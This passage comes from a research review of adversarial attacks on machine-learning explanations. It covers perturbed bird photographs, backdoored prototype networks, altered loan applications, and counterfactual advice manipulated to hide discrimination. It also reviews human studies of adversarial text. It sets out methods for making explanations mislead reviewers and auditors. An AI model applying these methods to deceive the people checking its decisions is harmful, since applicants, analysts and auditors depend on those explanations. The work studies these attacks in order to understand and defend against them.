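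The 160 participants saw a photograph and two classes, and had to predict which class the model would choose rather than judge a label. When the model was wrong, the two choices were its label and the true class. For one picture of an accordion, the choices were "accordion" and "breastplate". A quarter of the participants had no explanation. The others saw heat maps, four example pictures (two from each class), or both.

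The table gives the chance that a typical participant predicted correctly, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Photograph | No explanation | Heat maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, model right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| ordinary, model wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| naturally difficult, model wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Without an explanation, people expected the model to classify a photograph as they would, so their predictions were nearly always right when it did and usually wrong when it didn't. Heat maps almost doubled the share of correct predictions on the difficult photographs, but only to about half, which is what guessing between two choices would achieve. Folke and colleagues write that heat maps improved predictions about four times as much as examples did, but their coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, give a ratio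 of about two.

The explanations also made people doubt the model when it was right, which matters because correct answers are much more common than wrong ones. For a classifier that is right on three out of four ordinary photographs, heat maps would raise the overall share of correct predictions by about two percentage points, and examples would lower it by more than five.

On the model's mistakes, the explanations had the same effect here as in Stock and Cisse's experiment, moving people's answers towards the model's wrong label. The results look opposite because the two experiments asked different questions. Someone asked to predict what the model will call an accordion is correct to answer "breastplate", and can do so without believing it, but someone asked whether the label suits the picture is wrong to agree with it.

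The displays differed too. Participants in the prediction task always saw the whole photograph, so they could infer from a bright area in an odd place that the model had focused on the wrong thing. The workers who saw only eight patches could not tell that a patch was an odd choice. The prediction task also hid the model's label. On a familiar object, the label is what reveals an error, since anyone who sees "breastplate" next to an accordion can reject it without a heat map. The ability this experiment tested is more useful to a developer, or to someone deciding in advance which pictures to leave to the model.

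Folke and colleagues suggest that heat maps helped more on the difficult photographs because the classifier tends to rely on strange features there, and the map shows this. An attack such as ADV² can remove that warning by keeping the bright area on the accordion while the label changes. An uninformative map may even be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people studied a classifier's decisions with or without explanations, then predicted new decisions without explanations. Those who had studied uninformative explanations predicted less accurately than those who had seen none. Nobody had attacked the maps in that experiment, but a reviewer who learns how a model works from manipulated maps could be misled in the same way and could apply the wrong idea to photographs that the attacker never touched.

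## Bird species explained by similar pictures

Most people can tell a bird from a dog but not a California gull from a Western gull. In the framework, such people have partial expertise (S6), and they may accept the wrong gull species even when an expert would find the photograph clear.

Much of the research uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Several classifiers trained on it explain their labels by showing similar pictures.

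### How a prototype network classifies

ProtoPNet, on which many later designs build, stores small patches of its training photographs as prototypes and compares each new photograph with them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe the steps. A neural network first divides the photograph into a coarse grid and describes each cell with a list of 128 or 256 numbers. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The model measures the distance d between the prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity score:

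s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small positive constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, the model keeps only the score of the best-matching cell. It then multiplies these scores by weights, adds them up for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. Hoffmann and colleagues used ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.

The prototypes start as numbers that no one could display, so the last stage of training replaces each one with the closest patch from a real photograph of its species. The reviewer sees a box on the new photograph and, next to it, the stored patch that matches the boxed area.

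The following example uses invented distances, two prototypes per species and weights of 1. The perturbation changes only one distance.

| Prototype | Distance before | Similarity before | Distance after | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California gull, eye | 0.2 | 1.79 | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| California gull, legs | 0.3 | 1.47 | 0.3 | 1.47 |
| **California gull, total** | | **3.26** | | **3.26** |
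| Western gull, bill | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Western gull, back | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| **Western gull, total** | | **2.35** | | **3.65** |

The label changes from "California gull" to "Western gull" because one patch of the photograph is now closer to the stored Western gull bill. The score rises faster as the distance shrinks, so one very close match can outweigh several fair ones. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 would add 2.2 to the score, more than either California prototype contributes.

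The explanation comes from the same similarity scores as the label, so the explanation for the new label shows patches of Western gulls. However, the matched patches may not look alike to a person.

### What makes a match convincing

The reviewer can compare the box with the stored patch even without knowing the species. If the stored patch shows a bill, the box has to contain a bill, or something that could pass for one, to deceive the reviewer. The network's match doesn't guarantee this resemblance, because the network compares lists of numbers, which can be similar even when the patches look different.

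A reviewer without a field guide will find it harder to check whether the stored patch is typical of the predicted species. The last stage of training ensures that the patch comes from a photograph of that species, but it might show a branch, or feathers that fifty other species share. The match must still agree with what the reviewer knows, so someone who knows that gulls are white and grey would reject a match with a pink wing.

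General prototypes make the attack easier. Suppose both gulls gain 6 points from a white head, grey wings and a yellow bill, and the California gull leads by 0.3 because of its legs. The attacker only has to overcome that small lead, and the screen can still show heads, wings and bills that match. Some later networks let several species share a prototype, so the same match can appear under any of their labels, which makes the explanation ambiguous (A.3).

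### Attacks that alter the picture

Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the place where the network finds a match. They took a photograph that the network labelled correctly, chose a prototype p that it had matched sensibly, such as a head with a head, and looked for the perturbation that would

maximise s(new place, p) − s(old place, p), where no pixel value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255

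In one example, the network then matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The formula has no term for the label, but the researchers evaluated only photographs whose label stayed correct. The label can stay correct because the model keeps the best score for each prototype wherever it occurs in the photograph, so moving a strong match to another place leaves the species' total high.

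Hoffmann and colleagues ran the attack on 200 photographs for each of two networks and succeeded on 99.5% and 93.0% of them. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five strongest matches moved, so the whole explanation did not necessarily change. A match between a head and a stomach would look absurd even to a layperson. It could reduce trust in the model (A.1), but it would not persuade a reviewer with partial expertise. Hoffmann and colleagues say that such flaws are easy to detect on birds and worry more about medical images.

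A less prominent result in the same paper is more relevant to wrong labels. An ordinary attack of the same strength, aimed only at the label, reduced both networks' accuracy to zero. Because of how these networks work, each wrong species must have come with its own matches. The researchers did not examine whether those matches looked convincing.

Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the attack on the matches to 34.0% and 27.0%. Accuracy under the ordinary attack rose to 15.8% and 24.2%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Even without an attacker, the protected networks would show a reviewer the wrong species for about four photographs in ten.

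In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) had already attacked an older prototype network that compares whole images of digits. They optimized perturbations to increase the distance to prototypes of the correct digit and reduce the distance to the others, with a penalty for changing the predicted label. One image of a 2 was originally closest to a prototype of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, its closest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, and the nearest prototype of a 2 was at 1.12. The network still classified the image as a 2 because its last layer combines the distances to all 15 prototypes.

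Zheng and colleagues write that the altered images they print were closest to prototypes of the wrong digit, but their table shows this for only four of the five. The altered 7 was still closest to a prototype of a 7. Over the whole test set, altered images were about as far from prototypes of the correct digit as from those of the nearest wrong one, so the explanation no longer supported the right answer but did not clearly support a wrong one either. The perturbations were also large, at up to 0.3 per pixel.

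Both attacks leave the predicted label unchanged. Vadillo and colleagues used dogs instead of birds to illustrate the case in which the label is wrong and similar pictures support it. Their explanation method shows the three training images of the predicted class that are closest to the photograph in the classifier's internal representation. They altered a photograph of a Labrador retriever so that the model labelled it "Doberman". If they had controlled only the label, the three closest Doberman pictures would have looked little like the photograph. They therefore chose three Doberman pictures that also contained a dog resembling the Labrador, and moved the altered photograph towards them in the internal representation.

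Vadillo and colleagues classify this as A.3 with an ambiguous explanation, suited to reviewers with medium or partial expertise. The attacker can only show pictures from the training set, so it must already contain three suitable ones. Two similar gull species would make a stronger example, because Labradors and Dobermans are well-known breeds and many people without special knowledge would reject the label.

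Classifiers that compare pictures resist some attacks slightly better than ordinary ones. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested a nearest-neighbour classifier (kNN), which chooses the most common class among the 20 most similar training pictures. On everyday photographs with perturbations meant to deceive many classifiers, an ordinary network was right 5.93% of the time and kNN 7.59%. A version that also compared small patches reached 8.16%. These perturbations did not target the comparison, so an attacker who targeted it could probably remove this small advantage.

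### Attacks that alter the model

An attacker with access to training can do much more. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced each prototype of a trained bird classifier, ProtoViT, with the patch from car photographs that the model represented with the most similar numbers, then retrained the last layer. The best of three versions classified 87.2% of the birds correctly before the change and 85.7% after it. The smallest version fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the strongest reason for the label "Least Auklet" is that the bird's eye resembles a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

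Anyone would notice the headlight, but the researchers also tried prototypes from 13 bird species that are not among the 200 classes, and the best version was still right 85.6% of the time. A reviewer with partial expertise would have little reason to object to these explanations, since they show birds, and often presumably the right part of a bird. But the birds are the wrong species, so the explanations give no information about what a Least Auklet looks like.

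The car experiment shows that a prototype can help the network identify the right species without depicting that species, so a reviewer cannot infer from a correct label that the displayed reasons are good.

The training photographs can have a similar effect even if nobody tampers with the prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the pictures of 100 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species unchanged. One network trained on this mixture correctly identified 80.19% of test pictures with the same compression, but only 44.75% of the originals. It had evidently learned to recognise species by traces of compression, yet the explanations still showed only parts of birds. Mixed file formats could cause the same problem by accident. Adding random compression to all species during training mostly solved it.

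Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, using skin-lesion images and bone X-rays. A small pattern in a corner of the image switched the label. In a "disguising" attack, the explanation stayed close to the original, as in A.3. In a "red herring" attack, the explanation also changed and could show new evidence for the wrong label, as in A.2.1. On skin lesions, the most vulnerable network changed its answer for 91.0% of images with the disguising attack and 97.3% with the red herring. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

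The table separates attacks on the input from attacks that need control over training.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Label | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | the input | right | other digits as the closest match |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, moved match | the input | right | a match in an absurd place |
| Vadillo and colleagues, nearest examples | the input | wrong | chosen pictures that fit both classes |
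| Hoffmann and colleagues, compression | the training pictures | right on compressed pictures | bird parts, but not the compression |
| Baniecki and Biecek, replaced prototypes | the model | usually right | cars, or birds of other species |
| Baniecki and Biecek, backdoors | the model and the input | wrong | the original reasons or new ones |

Baniecki and Biecek suggest *concept bottleneck models* for uses where security matters. These models first predict named features, such as "yellow bill", and then compute the label from them. A reviewer can check a named feature against the photograph more easily than an unexplained pair of patches. Baniecki and Biecek did not attack such a model, so the case for its advantage so far rests on its design.

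### Wrong species that people accept

*HIVE* (2021), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, evaluated four kinds of visual explanation, including two from the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and did not differ enough between correct and incorrect predictions for people to tell which predictions were correct.

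*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the questions were poorly suited to prototype networks. Participants had to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and they saw the prototypes sorted by class, without scores showing how strongly each one matched. The objection is partly reasonable, because a reviewer who sees a weak match may doubt the label. But an attack like the one in the gull example raises this score, so displaying it could also help the attacker.

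Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen measured how often people accept the wrong species. For each type of explanation, about 60 laypeople each judged 30 bird photographs, half of them wrongly labeled. They first saw six pictures of the predicted species, which gave them more knowledge than many reviewers would have. The kNN group then saw up to five similar training pictures. Two other classifiers, CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr, select their pictures by comparing small patches and can mark the matching patches with boxes.

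The acceptance rates below follow from the accuracy and overall acceptance that the researchers report.

| What people saw with the label | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| confidence score only | 89.9% | 58.8% |
| similar pictures (kNN) | 96.3% | 66.8% |
| similar pictures (EMD-Corr), boxes hidden | 92.9% | 64.6% |
| the same pictures with boxes | 84.9% | 49.7% |
| similar pictures (CHM-Corr), boxes hidden | 92.7% | 61.2% |
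| the same pictures with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% |

Similar pictures without boxes made people more likely to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong. Similar pictures also reduced accuracy in the earlier experiment on dog breeds. However, the comparison with the confidence score alone is imperfect because each classifier made different mistakes, so each group judged different photographs.

Comparing the same pictures with and without boxes avoids that problem. The boxes reduced acceptance of wrong labels by about 15 percentage points and of right labels by 7 or 8. The researchers suggest that people became suspicious when a box fell on the background or another uninformative patch. If so, boxes make the attacker's task harder, because the attacker needs matching patches as well as a picture of a similar bird. Even with boxes, people accepted nearly half of the wrong labels.

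These were mostly the classifiers' own mistakes, not the result of an attack. Classifiers tend to confuse species that look alike, so their mistakes are often more plausible than a wrong species picked at random by an attacker. But the pictures, unlike those in the attack on the Labrador, were not chosen to persuade anyone.

The effects appear larger for some individual pictures, but very few people judged each one. Both kNN and CHM-Corr labelled one flycatcher as the wrong species. All four people who saw the kNN pictures accepted the label, and all three who saw the CHM-Corr pictures with boxes rejected it. In the same researchers' tests on everyday objects, two classifiers labelled a tow truck "cab". Three of the six people who saw similar pictures accepted the label, whereas everyone who saw no explanation rejected it.

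Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen overstate their case when they call the tow truck clear evidence that explanations can fool people. They count six people who saw no explanation, but these may be the same three people counted in two comparisons. If half of all people would accept "cab" with or without an explanation, a group of three would all reject it one time in eight. The researchers also picked this picture from thousands because it showed the effect.

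Participants confused some pairs of bird species more often than others. When kNN labeled a California gull "Western gull", 21 participants failed to reject the label, more than for any other pair. The same pair was among the five most confusing for every classifier that showed similar pictures. An attacker who targets such a pair needs a much less convincing explanation than an attacker who has to pass a gull off as a tern.

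## Loan applications and network alerts

A loan officer or a security analyst checking a flagged website often has only a row of values to review, such as the applicant's income, age and years at the current address, whereas someone who doubts a bird classifier can look at the bird. According to *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), people notice altered values in a table more readily than altered pixels, but that helps only if they can compare the altered values with the originals. An officer who reads "€2,880" can't tell that the applicant really earns €2,400. As with the stickers on the stop sign, the perturbation can be visible as long as it looks ordinary.

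### What makes an altered application believable

Every value has to stay within a permitted range, so an age cannot be negative and a yes-or-no field cannot hold 0.4. The values also have to fit together, so a 22-year-old applicant cannot have 15 years of full-time work. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) uses the term *consistency* for this requirement, and *feasibility* for the fact that attackers cannot modify some of the data. For example, applicants state their own income, but a credit agency may supply the list of missed payments.

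An altered record can meet all these conditions and still fail because it changes a field that someone verifies. An officer who asks for a payslip will discover a false income, but may never ask for proof of how long the applicant has lived at an address. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, therefore gave each field a weight and measured a perturbation as

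d(δ) = (v₁δ₁)² + (v₂δ₂)² + …

where δᵢ is the change to field i and vᵢ is the importance of that field to an expert. Their attack minimises

L(f(x₀ + δ), y′) + λ√d(δ)

where y′ is the label the attacker wants. If a step takes a value outside the range found in the data, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

In this invented example, a bank's model scores loan applicants on only two fields, monthly income and years at their current address. The average applicant earns €3,000 and has been at the same address for seven years. Each €1,000 above or below average raises or lowers the score by 1, and each year above or below average raises or lowers it by 0.1. The bank approves applicants who score zero or more.

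The applicant earns €2,400 and has lived at the address for seven years, which gives a score of −0.6 and a refusal. The table gives changes in standard deviations so that the fields are comparable. One standard deviation is €1,000 for income and five years for time at the address. The officer's weights are 0.9 for income and 0.2 for time at the address, and the weighted size of a change δ is √d(δ).

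| Application | Monthly income | Years at address | Score | Size of change | Weighted size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | €2,400 | 7 | −0.6 | – | – |
| Smallest change | €2,880 | 8.2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Smallest weighted change | €2,500 | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Income left alone | €2,400 | 13 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The weighted attack makes a change almost twice as large as the smallest one that would work, but with only half the weighted size. It still adds €100 to the income, because a weight discourages a change without forbidding it. If the bank asks for payslips, the applicant has to leave the income unchanged and claim 13 years at the address. That is well within the permitted range, but if the same form says the applicant moved to the country ten years ago, the record contradicts itself. Limits on individual fields cannot prevent this.

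### How well the weighted attack worked

Ballet and colleagues tested the attack on four credit datasets, using a separate neural network for each. They compared it with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest unweighted change. The last column gives the average weighted distance from an application to the most similar real one.

| Data | Success, weighted attack | Success, DeepFool | Weighted size, weighted attack | Weighted size, DeepFool | Nearest real application |
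|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.091 |
| Credit card default | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Australian credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.263 | 0.055 |
| Lending Club loans | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.062 |

As in the invented example, the weighted attack made larger changes overall (1.7 times as large on average) but smaller changes to the fields that carry the most weight. On three of the data sets, the altered application was closer to the original than the nearest real application was. On the Australian data, it was almost four times as far away, so the changes there were hardly "imperceptible".

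The attack is white-box, and a real application form would expose other limits. Ballet and colleagues left out fields with unordered categories, such as the purpose of a loan, and treated whole numbers as continuous, so an altered application could list 2.3 dependants.

The weights are a bigger weakness, because no loan officer took part. The researchers used each field's correlation with the outcome as a stand-in for expert judgement. The correlation measures how informative a field is across the data set, which may differ from how likely an officer is to check it. A low weight also allows a large change, which can attract attention even in an unimportant field. Ballet and colleagues give the applicant's number of pets as an example of such a field. An officer probably won't care whether an applicant has one dog or two, but might well notice if the application lists 14.

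*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single weighted measure with four separate ones. *Proximity* is the distance between the original and altered records, and *sparsity* is the number of fields that changed. *Sensitivity* divides each change by the field's usual variation, so a change counts for more in a field that hardly varies. *Deviation* accounts for how fields usually vary together.

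Suppose age and years of work have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a deviation of 1.05, while raising one and lowering the other gives 3.16, even though the ordinary distance is 1.41 in both cases. This measure comes closer to checking consistency than a range does. But the formula applies only to the change, not to the finished record, so a typical change can still produce an impossible combination of values.

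He and colleagues used these measures to compare five attacks on four models and 11 data sets. They describe Ballet's attack but left it out of the comparison. None of the four measures takes explanations into account.

### An unimportant field becomes the reason for approval

Ballet's attack relies on fields that the model weighs more heavily than the expert does. An accurate explanation shows the officer this mismatch. In the invented example, the applicant who claims 13 years at the address gets −0.6 from income and +0.6 from the address. A system that lists these contributions would give the address as the only reason for the approval. If the model had relied on pets, the system would list pets as the reason instead.

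The smallest unweighted change, by contrast, gives contributions of −0.12 and +0.12, so the explanation looks unremarkable. But a reviewer who checks the payslip may notice that the income is false.

To deceive an officer who also sees the model's explanation, an applicant therefore needs to alter a field that the officer rarely verifies but considers a good reason to approve a loan. Years at an address may qualify, since a long stay suggests stability. Changing the score also changes the explanation, because the fields' contributions add up to the score. Ballet and colleagues minimise a loss that has no term for the explanation, so their method would find a suitable field only by chance.

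### Applicants, outsiders and lenders

Not every attacker wants an approval. The table shows how the requirements change with the attacker's interest.

| Attacker | What they can alter | Who has to believe it | Label | What the explanation has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | their own statements | the loan officer (S3) | a wrong approval | give a reason the officer accepts |
| Outsider with access to the application | some of its fields | the applicant (S4 and S8) | a right refusal | recommend something believable that will not help |
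| Lender | the model and the explanation method | an auditor or the applicant (S3 and S4) | whatever the lender wants | hide a discriminatory reason |

The applicant aims for a supported misclassification (A.2.1). Since the model's decision outweighs the officer's, the applicant only needs the officer to see nothing on the screen that makes them query the approval. The applicant's main difficulty is not knowing the model. Ballet and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a substitute model by querying the real one, but a bank would probably notice someone submitting hundreds of applications.

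Whether the altered application is an adversarial example also depends on whether the change is true. Falsely claiming 13 years does not change the applicant's chance of repaying. If the applicant actually stays another six years, the approval is a mistake only when those extra years have no bearing on whether they repay.

An outsider might be a broker who earns a fee each time a client reapplies. Suppose the broker changes the client's years at the address from 7 to 12.5. The score rises to −0.05, so the bank still refuses, but the counterfactual explanation now gives the extra monthly income needed for approval as €50 instead of the correct €600. The client earns the extra €50 and reapplies with the true address history, which gives a score of −0.55 and another refusal.

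This attack works only if the explanation fits the label but not the case (A.1.1). The bank's criteria are secret, so the client has nothing to check the advice against (S4). The client also acts on the advice more than on the refusal (S8). A loan officer who knew the client's history could notice the mistake, and so could the client if the letter listed the values the model used.

A lender can alter the model instead of the application. It may want to conceal that it refuses people because of sex or race by citing a respectable reason such as income. A reviewer who checks a single decision may not notice, because "income too low" can be a reasonable ground for refusing one woman even if men with the same income get loans. Detecting discrimination usually requires comparing many decisions, but the framework's reviewer looks at only one.

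### Advice that is cheaper for one group

An auditor can compare how much applicants from different groups would have to change to be approved. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, measured this as the *cost* of a counterfactual explanation, the distance between a person's record and the record that the explanation recommends. If the average cost is similar for refused men and refused women, the advice looks fair.

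The explanation methods in the study search for a recommended record x′ that makes

λ(f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. In this formula, f is the probability of the favourable answer, so the first part is small when the model would approve x′. The second part is small when x′ is close to the person's own record x, and d is a distance rather than Ballet's weighted measure. The search starts at or near x and moves in small steps that lower the total, like a walker who always goes downhill. Such a walker stops in the first valley, even if a deeper one lies elsewhere. Two nearly identical people can start on opposite sides of a ridge and receive very different advice.

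Slack and colleagues trained ridges into their models, choosing each model together with a small perturbation δ. They wanted the model's advice to require equally large changes from both groups, but much smaller changes from the favoured group once δ was added. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough to have this effect.

They tested four search methods. The table shows the average costs for a model that predicts violent crime in US communities, where the protected group is mostly Black communities.

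| Search method | Protected group | Other communities | Other communities with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
| Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

With Wachter's method, an auditor would see advice that required almost equal changes from both groups, but the lender or agency could make the changes required of the favoured group 20 times smaller. With the other methods, it could make them between 2.3 and 4.5 times smaller.

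The results on German credit data, where women were the protected group, are weaker and less clear. Slack and colleagues report roughly twofold reductions, but some of their figures are inconsistent. For the prototype method, they list costs of 10.51 and 13.98 for the two groups but a difference of 0.06. They also say the manipulation does not reduce accuracy, although the accuracy of one of the crime models fell from 81.2% to 77.9%.

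The training objective also pushes the model's output for x + δ towards approval. The advice that asks for only small changes may therefore consist largely of δ, and some of the altered records may already count as approved. The broker in the invented example used the same shortcut of moving a record close to the approval threshold, where it needs only a small improvement.

None of this shows that an outsider could do the same to an honestly trained model. In a toy example, an ordinary model gave nearly the same advice with and without the perturbation. The manipulated model behaves more like one with a backdoor triggered by the perturbation δ.

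An auditor can look for such a trigger by making small changes to the records and comparing the advice. Starting the search from a slightly randomised record cut the reduction from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, although the model trained for that search was only 75.3% accurate. Using fewer fields in the search and training a smaller model also made the manipulation less effective, but accuracy dropped from about 80% to 72% with the smaller model. The manipulation also assumes that the owner knows which search method the auditor will use.

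### Alerts that an analyst has to check

Someone who runs a fraudulent website wants the detection model to label it "benign". If that fails, a misleading explanation may still help them. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, describe an analyst who reads the explanation before having a flagged site taken down. If the label "malicious" is right but the reasons look wrong, the analyst may treat the alert as a false alarm.

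In this case the attacker wants the reviewer to reject a correct label, so a poor explanation works better than a convincing one. This is an A.1 attack, but it targets one decision rather than general trust in the model. Vadillo and colleagues list malware detection under S4, but a professional analyst knows what a suspicious web address looks like, so medium or partial expertise fits better.

The alteration also has to satisfy two audiences, because visitors see the web page, while the model and the analyst work from values computed from it. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* proposes counting a perturbation as imperceptible if someone could make it in the page's source code without changing what visitors see, but this test doesn't cover what the analyst sees. For network traffic, the network's rules restrict the attacker by making many combinations of values impossible.

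Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, reported that such attacks work without access to the model's internals. On three security data sets, their method produced misleading explanations, either alone or together with wrong classifications.

Mia and Pritom could not reproduce this success. With no published code, they rebuilt the attack from its description and tried it on 50 records from each of four data sets, covering phishing, network intrusion, malware and fraudulent online shops. They counted an attempt as successful if the label stayed the same and the explanation came close to a chosen target. The attack succeeded on four of the 50 shop records (8%) and on none of the others. Kuppa and Le-Khac had reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on a different collection of malware.

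Even the successful example that Mia and Pritom print is unconvincing. The order of the fields by importance hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.975, where 1 means an identical order). The altered record also gave the length of a web address as a decimal number, which is impossible.

A second attack on single records did little better. Its rank correlations were all above 0.92, and it produced values far outside the normal range. These failures may come from the rebuilt code or the settings, so they do not prove that the original results were wrong. Another possible cause is that the records had only 8 to 29 fields, far fewer than the pixels in an image.

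The four attacks that gave the attacker control over the model or the explanation procedure were much more effective. They aimed to hide the influence of one chosen field. For example, a manipulated intrusion detector reduced the apparent importance of failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14, moving that field from first to third in the importance ranking. The detector also became less accurate, with its F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, falling from 82.1 to 76.9. Another attack changed only the comparison data that the explanation method used. Mia and Pritom call all four highly effective, but in their printed example of one attack, two of the three variants failed to hide the field.

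These results suggest that a security team should worry more about who can change its model and explanation software than about a single altered record. But the evidence concerns only explanations. An attacker who just needs the label "benign" does not have to manipulate the explanation too, and nobody in these tests asked analysts what they would do with a manipulated alert.

Models that produce their own explanations may give somewhat more stable ones. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports that its model's explanations were more stable than LIME's under one kind of perturbation on phishing data, but does not claim that they would withstand an attacker who adapts to the model.

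### What EU law asks of a credit model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, including, where appropriate, through measures against adversarial examples. Article 14 requires effective oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly and override it, and who remain aware of automation bias.

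Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15, do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

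Article 15 best fits the broker, an outsider who interferes with the system's output. It should also cover an applicant who submits false values to mislead the model. A lender that trains its own model to give unfair advice is not an unauthorised third party, so a regulator would have to rely on other provisions or on discrimination law. Article 86 entitles the refused applicant to a meaningful explanation, but it sets no test for whether the advice would still hold if someone's age changed by half a year.

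## Texts, and explanations given in words

Someone who reviews a text is in much the same position as the loan officer. They can see every word, including the altered ones, but have no original to compare the text with. Their one advantage is that they can tell whether a sentence sounds like something a person would write. An altered text therefore has to keep its meaning, read naturally and show no sign of tampering.

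Attacks that change single letters usually fail this test because readers notice misspellings and a spell checker can often correct them. Most of the research discussed here replaces whole words and measures a perturbation's size by the number of words changed.

### One changed word

Suppose a model gives each word in a film review a score, adds up the scores and labels the review "positive" if the total is above zero. The scores below are invented, and words not listed score zero. The main reason for a label is the word that counts most towards it.

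| Review | Word scores | Total | Label | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is simple but the acting is good. | simple −0.5, good +0.8 | +0.3 | positive | good |
| The plot is simple but the acting is decent. | simple −0.5, decent +0.4 | −0.1 | negative | simple |
| The plot is simple but the cast is good. | simple −0.5, cast +1.0, good +0.8 | +1.3 | positive | cast |

Replacing "good" with "decent" changes the label, although most readers would still call the review mildly positive. The main reason in the explanation is now "simple", which can be a complaint about a plot, so this is a supported misclassification (A.2.1). Replacing "acting" with "cast" changes the explanation but not the label. Every film has a cast, so a reader who looks at the explanation will find it odd (A.1).

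In a neural network, the importance of a word depends on the words around it. Replacing one word can therefore change the importance of words that the attacker did not change.

### How people read altered texts

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people film and business reviews altered by nine published attacks. The reviews were up to 50 words long, and each alteration had reversed the label a model gave. Participants first read five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order. They labelled each one "positive" or "negative" and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

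| Attack | People chose the original class | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

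If the two judgments were independent, about 29% of the altered texts would both keep their class and not arouse suspicion, compared with 70% of the unaltered ones. For FGA, the best attack on this measure, the figure would be 45%.

The perturbations probably changed how people understood only about 17% of the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues put the figure at 28%, but people also disagreed with the data set's labels for 11% of the unaltered texts.

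BAE and CLARE aroused less suspicion than most of the other attacks but changed the meaning most. Both use a language model to choose replacement words that fit a gap in a sentence. "Good" and "terrible" both fit the gap in "the acting is ___", so the altered text can read naturally but mean the opposite of the original. This may be why people chose the original class only slightly more often than chance.

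Readers were probably more suspicious than they would be in ordinary reading, because the questionnaire told them that a program had altered some of the texts. The researchers also sampled texts evenly by the share of words replaced, up to 40% for most attacks. Suspicion rose with that share, so an attack that changes one word in twenty may arouse less suspicion than the table's figures.

People suspected a computer in 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but in only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Finding the altered words was harder. Participants marked 45% of the altered words in texts they suspected, and 52% when they knew how many words the attack had changed.

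Dyrmishi and colleagues report that bad grammar did not make people more suspicious, but the researchers may have misread their own data. They asked participants whether each text respects grammar rules, and they seem to have counted "yes" as reporting an error. One sign of this is that texts altered by CLARE had the most apparent errors when participants saw only the altered text, but the fewest added errors when they also saw the original. If "yes" meant that the grammar was correct, then participants suspected more of the ungrammatical texts (73.0%) than of the grammatical ones (44.6%), as one would expect.

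### When a reader could defend either label

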